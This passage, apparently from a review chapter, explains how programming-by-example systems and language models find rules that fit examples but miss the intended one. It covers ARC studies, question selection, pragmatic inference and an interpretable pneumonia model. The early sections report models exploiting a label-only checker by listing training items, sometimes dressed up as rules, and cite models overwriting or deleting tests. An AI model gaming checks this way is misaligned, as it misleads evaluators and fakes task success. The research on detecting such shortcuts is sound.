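eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

It just repeats the labels. A checker that compares only the labels accepts both answers.

Helff and colleagues distinguish the red-car rule from the list by renaming the objects. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, while attributes such as "red" stay the same. The red-car rule still labels every train correctly, but the list fails because it uses the name train0, which no longer exists. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones.

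GPT-5 mini sometimes listed the eastbound trains one by one, from train0 to train9. GPT-5 once wrote something that looked more like a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. But each name belongs to one particular car, so this is still a list. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to conceal the shortcut, but the list may also have looked like a rule because the instructions asked for one.

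The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, with 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Hard tasks solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts, basic | Shortcuts, easy | Shortcuts, medium | Shortcuts, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
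| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 250 hard tasks, GPT-5 nano gave shortcuts on 184 and genuine rules on about 3%. A checker that compared only labels would have scored it at about 77% on these tasks and GPT-5 at about 50%, ranking the much weaker model higher.

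Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. None of the models without this training gave a shortcut, but the classification of OpenAI's models is an assumption because OpenAI has not published how it trained them. The training does not always lead to shortcuts, since OLMo-3 32B had it and gave none. OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, gave 13. GPT-5 mini gave more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, with none at low, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

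Most shortcuts came on the harder tasks, as one would expect if models fall back on a list when they can't find a rule. But GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the full results, so totals across models mostly reflect that model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts don't describe current ones.

The renaming test detects only rules that depend on names. Suppose every eastbound train in a task happened to have three cars. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has three cars" would pass, because renaming the cars doesn't change how many there are. The test uses the same trains under new names, so it cannot show whether a rule would work on different trains. In the file-name example, it would catch the lookup table but miss the other three kinds of mistake.

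The idea also works on some spreadsheet tasks. If we replace "Turing" with "Smith" in both the input and the output, the program that always returns "Turing" fails, while "the last word" and "the second word" both pass. The idea does not work when the correct output depends on what the words mean. For example, a correct table of states would fail if we replaced "NY" with an invented abbreviation.

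### Changing only the checker

The models differ in many ways besides their training, so comparing them can't establish that training caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the train tasks for about 500 steps, differing only in the checker that gave the reward. One checker compared labels on the original trains, and the other applied the rule to the renamed trains.

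With the label checker, the model's scores on the original and the renamed trains rose together until around step 250. After that, the score on the original trains kept rising, while the score on the renamed trains levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

This is good evidence that the label checker caused the shortcuts in this experiment, although there was only one run with each checker. Helff and colleagues note that they studied only one domain and that a larger model might develop differently during training. They also could not inspect the GPT-5 models' reasoning, so they can't tell whether those models explicitly planned to list the examples.

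A similar problem appeared much earlier in automated program repair. A repair system takes a faulty program and a set of tests, and searches for a change, or patch, that makes every test pass. In 2015, Qi and colleagues examined such patches and found that few of the patches that passed the tests were correct, and that many simply deleted functionality. Deleting code is an easy way to pass incomplete tests. Suppose a program crashes when it saves an empty file, and no test checks that it can save other files. Removing the save command stops the crash, and every test passes.

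Language models that write code can also interfere with the tests. Helff and colleagues cite earlier reports of models that overwrote tests or deleted the statements that check a result. A model that lists the trains doesn't alter the checker, but exploits its failure to enforce a requirement stated in the instructions.

### Right answers from unintended rules

ARC scores have the same weakness as a checker that compares only labels, because they are based on whether the output grids are correct, regardless of the rule behind them. Beger, Yi and colleagues tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The models received the grids as tables of digits, one digit per color. For each of 480 test grids, they had to give the output and state their rule in words.

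The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule uses the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule works on every demonstration but uses a different idea. An *incorrect* rule fails on at least one demonstration. The table gives the results for models that could also run Python code, along with earlier data on people, who solved the puzzles as pictures. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids.

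| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73% | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The figure for people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify 18.8% of the human rules. If all of those were unintended, the human share would be about the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, since 91% of the classified human rules were intended.

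Many unintended rules relied on the digits. In one puzzle, the order of the colors' numeric codes happened to predict which color had to be overwritten in every demonstration, and o3 used that order instead of the objects' positions. People who saw pictures had no digits to use, so part of the difference between people and models may come from the format. Beger and colleagues reply that the usual claims about humanlike reasoning rest on scores from this same format.

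Other rules used an easier measurement in place of the intended concept. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, Claude chose the color that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box. This worked on the demonstrations and would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail on a slightly different stack in which another shape filled a smaller fraction of its box than the bottom one did.

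For 52% of its wrong grids, o3 stated an unintended rule that matched every demonstration. By these percentages, o3 stated about 137 unintended rules, of which 76 gave the right output on the test grid and 61 came with a wrong one. Checking a single test grid therefore exposed fewer than half of them.

These results depend on the stated rules being the ones the models used. In nearly every case the researchers checked, the rule described the grid the model produced (98% for o3 with text input). Sorting the rules also required judgment. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average. In a separate test with three runs per puzzle, the model's type of rule stayed the same across all three only a little over half the time.

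Beger and colleagues also tested a form of renaming on a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves the puzzles logically unchanged. On the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The researchers call the study preliminary and suggest that the model has adapted too closely to the digits. Some of the drop could also come from the symbols being harder for the model to process.

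The best scores on both benchmarks have since passed 90%. These scores measure how often a system produces the right grids, regardless of which rules it used. In the ConceptARC study, o3 earned full credit for all 76 of its right answers that came from unintended rules.

### Programs written to explain wrong answers

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started with wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and searched for programs that would produce them. The human data contained 6,261 distinct wrong grids from 1,387 people. For each grid, a language model received a correct program for the puzzle and suggested changes to at most eight of its lines. The researchers ran the edited programs and kept those that reproduced the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids.

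This produced programs for 49% of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors of two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B (run at three levels of effort). LeGris and colleagues then ran the programs on the training examples. They call a program an "alternative rule" if it reproduces every training example as well as the wrong answer, and note that such a rule is arguably as valid as the official one.

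| Source of the errors | Programs that fit some training examples | Programs that fit all of them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.0% | 6.7% |

A programming-by-example system would reject most of these wrong rules, but not the small share that fits every example. That share was higher for the more accurate models, perhaps because a solver that fits the examples better makes fewer mistakes of the other kinds.

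A language model also sorted the programs by type of error. The most common type, with 45% of the human errors, used the right operation but the wrong attribute or input. In one puzzle, the solver must color the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer colored the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but fails the third. The same type of error made up 62% to 64% of the errors of the two most accurate model settings. Another 12% of the human errors left out part of the rule, for example by copying a pattern four times without rotating the copies, and 11% applied the wrong kind of transformation to the right objects. The classifier could not place 22%.

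On the half of the puzzles for which people had written correct programs, the programs behind people's wrong answers were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The editing procedure can shorten a program but not lengthen it, so the researchers repeated it with correct answers as the target. Those programs were only 5% shorter. Wrong rules therefore tend to be simpler than the right one. If the examples don't exclude such a rule, a preference for the shortest program will favor it.

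The rates of alternative rules look much too low beside the ConceptARC result, where 52% of o3's wrong grids came with a rule that matched every demonstration. The studies used different models and puzzles, which could explain some of the difference. LeGris and colleagues also acknowledge that their edits probably miss rules more elaborate than the correct one, and some of o3's unintended rules were very elaborate. One reduced every row to its shortest repeating segment and then did the same to the columns, in a puzzle that only required extracting an object. The classification is also approximate, since the whole procedure recovered the right type for at best 76% of 148 artificial errors of known type.

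Counts from systems that search for ARC programs directly are harder to compare. *MADIL* (2025) describes one that chooses programs by description length. On 21 training puzzles it found a solution that failed some or all of the test grids, and on another 62 it found nothing, though a solution seemed to be within its reach. Wrong solutions were more likely with fewer examples and when the system could use larger expressions.

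### More than one test grid

Testing a program on more grids can expose wrong rules that a single test grid misses. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had models write their rule as a Python program, then ran it on the demonstrations, the original test grid and several hundred other grids that follow the official rule. On 50 new puzzles made for the study, only 6% to 25% of the programs passed, depending on the model. Some of the failed programs may not have fit the demonstrations, so the failure rate is not the rate of spurious rules. For 20 older puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had succeeded, testing the passing programs on up to 10,000 more grids per puzzle exposed no faulty ones.

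The extra grids came from generators that stay close to the demonstrations. When the researchers used generators that vary the puzzles more widely, only about 3% of programs passed. In one puzzle, every demonstration is three cells wide and has one gray cell in each row, and that cell's position sets the row's color. The broader generator produces wider grids, divides each row into three regions and sets the row's color by which region contains the differently colored cell. A program that handles only columns one, two and three fails on those grids, but it is debatable whether that program is wrong, because nothing in the demonstrations shows that the rule depends on regions.

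The same study found that a model's correct program doesn't always match how the model answers other questions. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle but made a mistake on a related task, such as judging whether a new pair of grids followed the rule. Those mistaken answers agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time, so someone who used the program to predict them would usually have been wrong.

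Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 63% of all the test grids, which is roughly what it would have scored with one test grid per puzzle. Some of the failures may be mistakes in drawing the grid rather than wrong rules, since the models had to output every cell.

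Mondorf and colleagues tested whether the small number of examples was part of the problem by training a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles' own examples. With three examples per puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right and solved all ten test grids on 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it got 77% of the same grids right and solved all ten on 58% of puzzles. This network doesn't write programs, and more training data helps networks in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the idea that three examples don't rule out enough partial rules. The researchers could get the other 21 examples from a generator that already contained the correct rule, but a spreadsheet user would have to type them.

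## Asking the user for the missing information

Three programs still fit "Alan Turing" and "Grace Hopper". One returns the last word, one the second word, and one the text after the first space. A single three-word name would separate them. The system can find such a name without help by running the programs on the remaining rows and comparing the outputs. It can then ask the user about that row.

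### Rows on which the candidates disagree

A *distinguishing input* is an input on which two programs consistent with the examples give different outputs. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) combines automatic logic solvers with questions to an *oracle*, any source of the right output for a given input. One of its applications is disguised malware, where the malware itself can serve as the oracle because an analyst can run it on any input.

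The system finds a program that fits the examples, then looks for a second program that also fits and an input for which the two give different outputs. It asks the user for the correct output on that input, adds the answer to the examples and repeats the process. Each answer rules out at least one of the two programs. The process ends when the system can't find a second program that behaves differently, or when no program in the language fits all the examples.

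For the surname task, the system would ask the user for the correct output for "Ada King Lovelace", for which the three programs return "Lovelace", "King" and "King Lovelace". If the user types one of these, the system keeps only the program that returned it. If the user types something else, such as "Lovelace, Ada", the system rules out all three programs before filling in the column.

The question only distinguishes between these three programs. If the user answers "Lovelace", a program that returns the last word of names with up to three words, and "banana" for longer names, still fits. A solver that looks for any disagreement between fitting programs would next ask about a four-word name, and then perhaps a five-word one.

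A spreadsheet system can avoid this by asking only about rows in the column. If no name has four words, the banana program would fill in this column correctly but might fail on a name added later. Letting the solver generate inputs would cover future names, but it might produce a row like "q Q7 zz x", for which the user has no right answer in mind.

### The question that splits the candidates best

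When several rows would separate some of the candidates, the system has to choose which one to ask the user about. Suppose ten programs remain. On one row, nine give the same output and the tenth gives another. On a second row, the outputs split the programs into groups of five, three and two. Asking about the first row might remove only one program, whereas asking about the second removes at least five, as long as the user's answer matches one of the outputs.

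A *maximin* rule finds the fewest programs that each question could remove, and picks the question for which this number is largest. If every answer removes at least half of the candidates, ten questions are enough for a thousand programs, and 67 are enough for the 10^20 that Singh and Gulwani mention. Few people would answer 67 questions to fill in a short column, so the system still needs a good prior to narrow the candidates first. Ji and colleagues (2020) studied how to choose such questions for a human user.

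If the candidates have probabilities, the system can instead measure how much information it expects from the answer. Let q(y) be the total probability of the programs that output y on a given row. The expected information, in bits, is

−Σ q(y) · log2 q(y), summed over the possible outputs y

If ten programs are equally likely, the user's answer gives 1.49 bits of information on average when the programs' outputs split them five-three-two, and 0.47 bits when they split nine-one. For three equally likely surname programs, asking for the correct output on "Ada King Lovelace" gives log2(3) ≈ 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify which of them is right.

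### Letting a language model answer

In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) used the maximin rule but put the questions to a language model instead of the user. They used the unfilled rows to find where candidate programs disagree. Ellis and Gulwani had already used such rows to check whether a program's outputs look alike.

In their test on spreadsheet-style text, GPT-4o mini wrote 32 Python programs per task from a single example. The system discarded those that failed the example, ran the rest on four more rows, and treated programs with identical outputs as one candidate. It then chose a row, showed GPT-4.1 the competing outputs, and removed every candidate that didn't produce the output GPT-4.1 picked. It repeated this until one candidate was left. The table also covers one-dimensional versions of the ARC puzzles and Python functions. Each Python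 function had ten further inputs, and the models also saw a written description of the task. A task counts as solved if every output is right.

| Tasks | Random consistent program | GPT-4.1 predicts every output | GPT-4.1 answers selected questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 text tasks | 66.6% | 85.7% | 93.3% | 1.1 |
| 149 Python tasks | 70.6% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 1.1 |
| 124 one-dimensional puzzles | 24.0% | 41.9% | 71.8% | 1.3 |

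One question was usually enough. Choosing at random among the rows where candidates disagreed gave almost the same accuracy as careful selection and needed only 10% to 21% more questions, so careful selection matters little when there are few candidates and few rows. Careful selection helped more when Lee and colleagues gave the system more inputs to choose from.

These figures cover only tasks for which the models had written both right and wrong candidates. On the full set of text tasks, the questions raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.5%. On the full set of Python tasks, the gain depended on how the system obtained its candidates. When GPT-4o mini first listed different algorithms and then wrote code for each, the questions raised accuracy from 64.8% to 72.4%. When it wrote programs one after another, the questions raised accuracy only from 56.9% to 59.1%. Lee and colleagues attribute the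 small gain to tasks for which the model never wrote a correct program that the questions could help select.

A model that answers the questions probably shares the tendencies of the model that wrote the programs. Lee and colleagues suggest asking the user when the answering model has low confidence, but that would not help someone who wants "King" if the model is confident that the answer is "Lovelace".

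### Marking parts of the program

Users who can read code have another way to answer. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, illustrate this with the task of finding the most frequent pair of neighboring letters in a string. After three examples, their system proposes a program that returns the pair that comes first in alphabetical order. A programmer can see at once that alphabetical order is irrelevant, but with examples alone has to express this indirectly, by inventing a string whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy" with the output "zz".

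Alternatively, the programmer can mark a piece of the proposed program and tell the system that future programs must not contain it, must contain it, or must begin with it. The system also shows the result after each step of the program, so the programmer can see what an unfamiliar operation does.

Examples cannot convey some feedback of this kind. Reversing a list twice leaves it unchanged, so any correct program that handles a list has an equivalent that also reverses the list twice. Examples can distinguish only programs that compute different functions, so no number of examples will exclude the version with the useless steps.

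Peleg and colleagues tested the idea on 32 developers, most of whom had never used Scala, the language of the generated programs. One group could only give examples, another could only mark code, and a third could do both. The ranges below cover the study's three tasks.

| Feedback allowed | Median time per round | Average number of rounds | Sessions ending in a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
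| Examples only | 71–168 seconds | 2.5–4.5 | 28 of 33 |
| Marked code only | 50–61 seconds | 10.5–22.1 | 18 of 27 |
| Both | 54–96 seconds | 8.8–8.9 | 24 of 32 |

Marking code was quicker than inventing an example, but it took more rounds, and the total time did not differ significantly. Developers who could do both preferred marking code about two thirds of the time.

In the last column, developers who could only mark code ended with a correct program least often. This is a reason for caution, although the groups are small. Peleg and colleagues suggest that this group did worse because the intermediate results they saw came only from the initial example, whereas each added example shows what the program does on another input. Someone who has seen only two-word names could approve "the second word" as a part to keep. The system would then never propose "the last word", and the mistake would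 be harder to correct than if the user had said nothing about the code.

### What the choice of example reveals

The examples a user has already given may contain information that the system has not used. People who teach by example try to pick helpful ones, so a listener can infer something from their choice of one example over another. *Pragmatics*, the branch of linguistics that studies such inferences, has mathematical models of them. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) applied one of these models to programming by example.

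The model has three stages. A *literal listener*, L0, considers only whether a program h fits an example u, and treats all the programs that fit as equally likely. An *informative speaker*, S1, represents a user who favors examples that would lead the literal listener to the right program. A *pragmatic listener*, L1, assumes that the examples came from such a speaker and works backwards to the program:

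L0(h | u) = 1 / (number of programs that fit u) if h fits u, and 0 otherwise

S1(u | h) = L0(h | u) / Σ L0(h | u′), summed over all examples u′

L1(h | u) = S1(u | h) / Σ S1(u | h′), summed over all programs h′

Suppose a user wants a program that recognizes product codes, and there are only two candidates. One accepts only letters, and the other accepts letters optionally followed by digits. The user can give either "AB" or "AB12" as an example of a code the program should accept.

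| Stage | Example | Letters only | Letters, then optional digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | "AB" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener | "AB12" | 0 | 1 |
| Informative speaker | "AB" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Informative speaker | "AB12" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener | "AB" | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Pragmatic listener | "AB12" | 0 | 1 |

Both programs accept "AB", so the literal listener can't choose between them. But a user who wanted to allow digits would probably have shown some. The pragmatic listener therefore gives "letters only" a probability of 3/4, without any data about what earlier users wanted.

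When there are several examples, Pu and colleagues apply the speaker's formula to each one in turn, given those before it, and multiply the results. The pragmatic listener's advantage can be modest. In one illustration, the program is an unbroken segment on a row of four cells, and the user marks the two middle cells as filled. Four segments fit, and the literal listener gives each a probability of 25%. The pragmatic listener gives 31% to the segment that covers just those two cells, which is enough to rank it first.

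The method does not help with the three surname programs. If the user can choose between the Turing row and the "Ada King Lovelace" row, the Lovelace row would identify the intended program, while the Turing row fits all three. The informative speaker therefore picks the Turing row with probability 1/4 whichever program is intended, so the pragmatic listener who sees that row still rates the three programs equally likely. And if the user typed "Turing" only because it was the top row, the choice carries no information about the intended program.

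### How well people communicate with a pragmatic system

Pu and colleagues tested their system on patterns of colored symbols on a seven-by-seven grid, with 17,976 possible patterns. Forty-eight people recruited online had to get two "robots" to reproduce ten patterns each by placing symbols one at a time. One robot was a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one, but the participants did not know how the robots differed. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier. Several said they showed the pragmatic robot the corners or the outline of a pattern, but also had to mark the empty cells around the pattern for the literal robot.

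Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, repeated the comparison with *regular expressions*, a compact notation for patterns in text. Each of 30 participants had to communicate patterns made of zeros and ones. The half who could give only matching strings succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic system and 29 of 60 with the literal one. The other half, who could also give strings that do not match, succeeded in nearly every attempt with either system. Across both groups, the median number of examples was two with the pragmatic system and five with the literal one.

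The literal system chose at random among the patterns that fit, which makes it a weaker baseline than Flash Fill. Vaithilingam and colleagues could not use a shortest-first rule because one very short pattern matches every string and would always have been chosen. Pu and colleagues did compare their pragmatic system with a hand-written preference for patterns with fewer symbols, in a simulation with an ideal speaker. The pragmatic system needed 3.3 examples on average and the hand-written preference 3.8, a much smaller gap than the one between the pragmatic system and the literal robot.

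Both studies used small sets of programs because the calculation compares every program with every possible example. Vaithilingam and colleagues allowed only 350 patterns. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, avoided this limit by training one neural network to generate examples for a pattern and another to generate rival patterns. They then used the pragmatic formulas to pick the most informative of these examples, and trained the networks on the results over several rounds.

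Eleven people tried to communicate ordinary text patterns to the trained networks, with at most ten examples each. They succeeded 66.1% of the time with the pragmatic network and 43.4% with one trained on random examples. A third network, trained on examples people had written for 400 patterns, reached 58.7%, and its difference from the pragmatic network was within the margin of error. Vaduguru and colleagues therefore matched the benefit of training on human examples while using them only to choose the best version of their network.

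In all three studies, participants could see the target and learned immediately whether the system had inferred it correctly, but a spreadsheet user gets no such feedback. The studies measure how well people can convey a rule they already know exactly.

### Questions about hidden Python functions

General-purpose code is a harder test. In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) had language models work out what 1,114 hidden Python functions do. For each function, the model starts with ten examples and can then choose new inputs and see the outputs, up to 30 examples in total. It can also submit two programs to an automatic tester, which checks each one for an input where it differs from the hidden function and reports any it finds.

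Of 18 models from early 2025 or before, the best, o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions and the weakest on 4.8%. The better models generally asked for fewer examples: o3-mini averaged 16 and the weakest model 29. When Wei and colleagues revealed the functions' names, such as "is_palindrome", every model did better, and o3-mini rose to 59.5%. A few words from the user can therefore give a model information that it did not get from its own questions.

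In *CodeARC*, the models choose their own questions. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses the expected-information rule instead. Its system samples programs from a language model, weights them by the model's probabilities, and runs them on a fixed set of generated inputs. It then groups the programs that give the same outputs on all these inputs. The system asks the user about the input with the highest expected information, discards the programs whose output differs from the answer, and stops when one group has more than half of the remaining weight.

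A short argument limits the number of questions. Let p be the initial weight of the group that contains the intended program. If the programs that agree with an answer had a fraction q of the total weight, discarding the others multiplies the intended group's share by 1/q. Suppose that every answer is worth at least γ bits, so that q is never more than 2^(−γ). After T answers, the intended group has a share of at least p · 2^(γT), and the system stops once this passes one half, if not before. The number of questions is therefore at most

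⌊ (1/γ) · log2( 1 / (2p) ) ⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the 40-bit program from the discussion of description length, p is at least 2^(−40), so if every answer is worth at least one bit, 40 questions are enough. The earlier guarantee of less than 5% error required 615 random examples with their outputs. The system still needs 615 random inputs to get the same guarantee, but the user has to supply the outputs for only 40 of them.

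The saving depends on the system returning the right group. Chan and Cotterell prove that the system returns a wrong group exactly when some group that started with more weight agrees with every answer it received. This can easily happen in the surname task. With the earlier split of 80% for "the last word" and 20% for "the second word", one group already has more than half of the weight, so the system returns "the last word" without asking about "Ada King Lovelace". And if none of the generated inputs has three words, the two programs fall in the same group and the system can't distinguish them.

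Chan and Cotterell found that the language models were overconfident in this way. For all six that they tested, the heaviest group was right far less often than its weight implied. Even so, asking better questions helped most of them. These are the results when each system started with ten examples:

| Model | Accuracy, model chooses questions | Accuracy, information rule | Examples used, model chooses | Examples used, information rule |
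|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% | 27.6 | 25.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |

The largest gain was 22 percentage points, and Ministral-8B got worse. The models that chose their own questions could also use the automatic tester twice during the task, while the information rule did not use it. Within Chan and Cotterell's system, other ways of choosing questions gave about the same accuracy but took more rounds. Much of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from keeping many weighted candidates and discarding those that fail, and the information rule mainly reduces the number of questions.

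These are small models, and even the best result leaves more than half of the functions unsolved. Chan and Cotterell attribute the remaining failures partly to the models' limited ability to write a program that fits the examples. Asking the user a question can rule out wrong candidates, but if the correct program is not among the candidates, finding it requires a better source of them.

### When the answer is wrong

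The hidden functions in these experiments return the correct output for every question. But a person may not have decided what to do with "Ada King Lovelace" until the system asks, so the question can be useful even before the user answers it. A user compiling family names might still type "Lovelace" out of habit, although Ada's family name was King. The system would then discard "the second word", the program that returns "King".

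A mistaken answer does more harm when the question is well chosen, because one answer removes so many candidates. If all the other examples are two-word names, the choice between "the last word" and "the second word" depends on one answer, a situation Si and Zhang call a margin of one.

The system could check the answer by asking about another three-word name, such as "Vincent van Gogh". If the user types "van Gogh", none of the three programs fits both answers, but the system can't tell whether the user made a mistake or wants a rule that treats "van" as part of the surname.

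## What people can and cannot learn by reading the program

When neither the examples nor the answers to questions settle the matter, somebody can still open the program and read it. The best-known success of this kind concerns a rule that a computer learned from hospital records. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models was a set of readable rules, which included

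HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the data did contain this pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than average. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner.

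An example with invented numbers shows why the rule is dangerous. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of all patients die. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the recorded death rate for asthmatic patients is 5%, and a model trained on those records will predict 5% for the next one. That prediction is right as long as the hospital keeps sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. If the hospital sends the patient home because of the prediction, the risk is 20%.

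Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because they received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data. Caruana (2022) notes that a model scores well on tests by learning patterns like this one. He also says that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under the usual care, but that it needs to be corrected before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

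The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a weight. (The score is the chance that the model rates a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) But the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it. They worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that they couldn't see, for instance one for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this mistake by changing a single weight.

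### What the readers had to know

Noticing the problem with the asthma rule took very little expertise, since most people know that asthma affects breathing. Explaining it required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics, which isn't in the rule. Repairing it is harder still, because setting the weight to zero makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, which still understates the danger for patients who stay at home. Nobody can estimate the correct weight from records of patients in intensive care, so an expert has to choose it.

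Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data two decades later with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_j is a curve that a doctor can look at, such as risk against age. The whole model is 56 graphs, one for each of the 46 features and ten pairs. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. It scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read.

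The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others that the 1990s project had not recognized. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American science association AAAS, explains why the earlier project missed the chest-pain pattern. The neural network had probably picked it up, but the old rule-based system had not learned a rule about chest pain. Reading that system's rules therefore revealed the asthma problem in the data but not this one.

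These newer findings are also less clear-cut than the asthma rule. Reading the model revealed patterns worth investigating, but people can't determine their causes from the model alone. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that patients with chest pain get earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating this before editing the model. The curve for age has a small jump at 67, which might reflect retirement and its effect on health insurance. It has another at 86, which might reflect a change in how doctors treat the very old, or might be an accident of the sample.

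A readable model can also be too large to check in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with nearly 4,000 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the paper, they discussed only three patients and the six terms that contributed most to each one's risk. That can explain a prediction, but a term like the asthma one could easily be among the thousands they didn't discuss.

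### Few users open the program

Researchers found the asthma rule while deciding whether a model was safe for patients. Users of programming by example have less at stake. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) tested whether these users benefit from seeing the program.

Their tool, FlashProg, learns to extract tables from text files. The user highlights a few pieces of text, and FlashProg colors everything its top-ranked program would extract. Mayer and colleagues added two features. A program viewer describes the program in English and lists alternatives for each part of it. A question panel finds a place where likely programs give different results and asks the user what the tool should highlight there. Such places are much like the distinguishing inputs in the previous section.

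Twenty-nine people, whose programming experience ranged from none to almost 20 years, each extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results, and a log from biology experiments. Each person used a different interface for each file, and the researchers rotated which interface went with which file. They counted errors at 31 places they had picked in advance as likely to cause mistakes. In the biology log, for example, the obvious way to extract the data misses one of the five experiments.

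People made fewer errors when the basic interface was supplemented with either questions or a program viewer, and they took about as long. The evidence is stronger for the questions (p = 0.01) than for the program viewer (p = 0.06). The paper calls both results significant, but the second p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Errors did not differ significantly between the two additions, so the study doesn't show that asking questions works better than showing programs.

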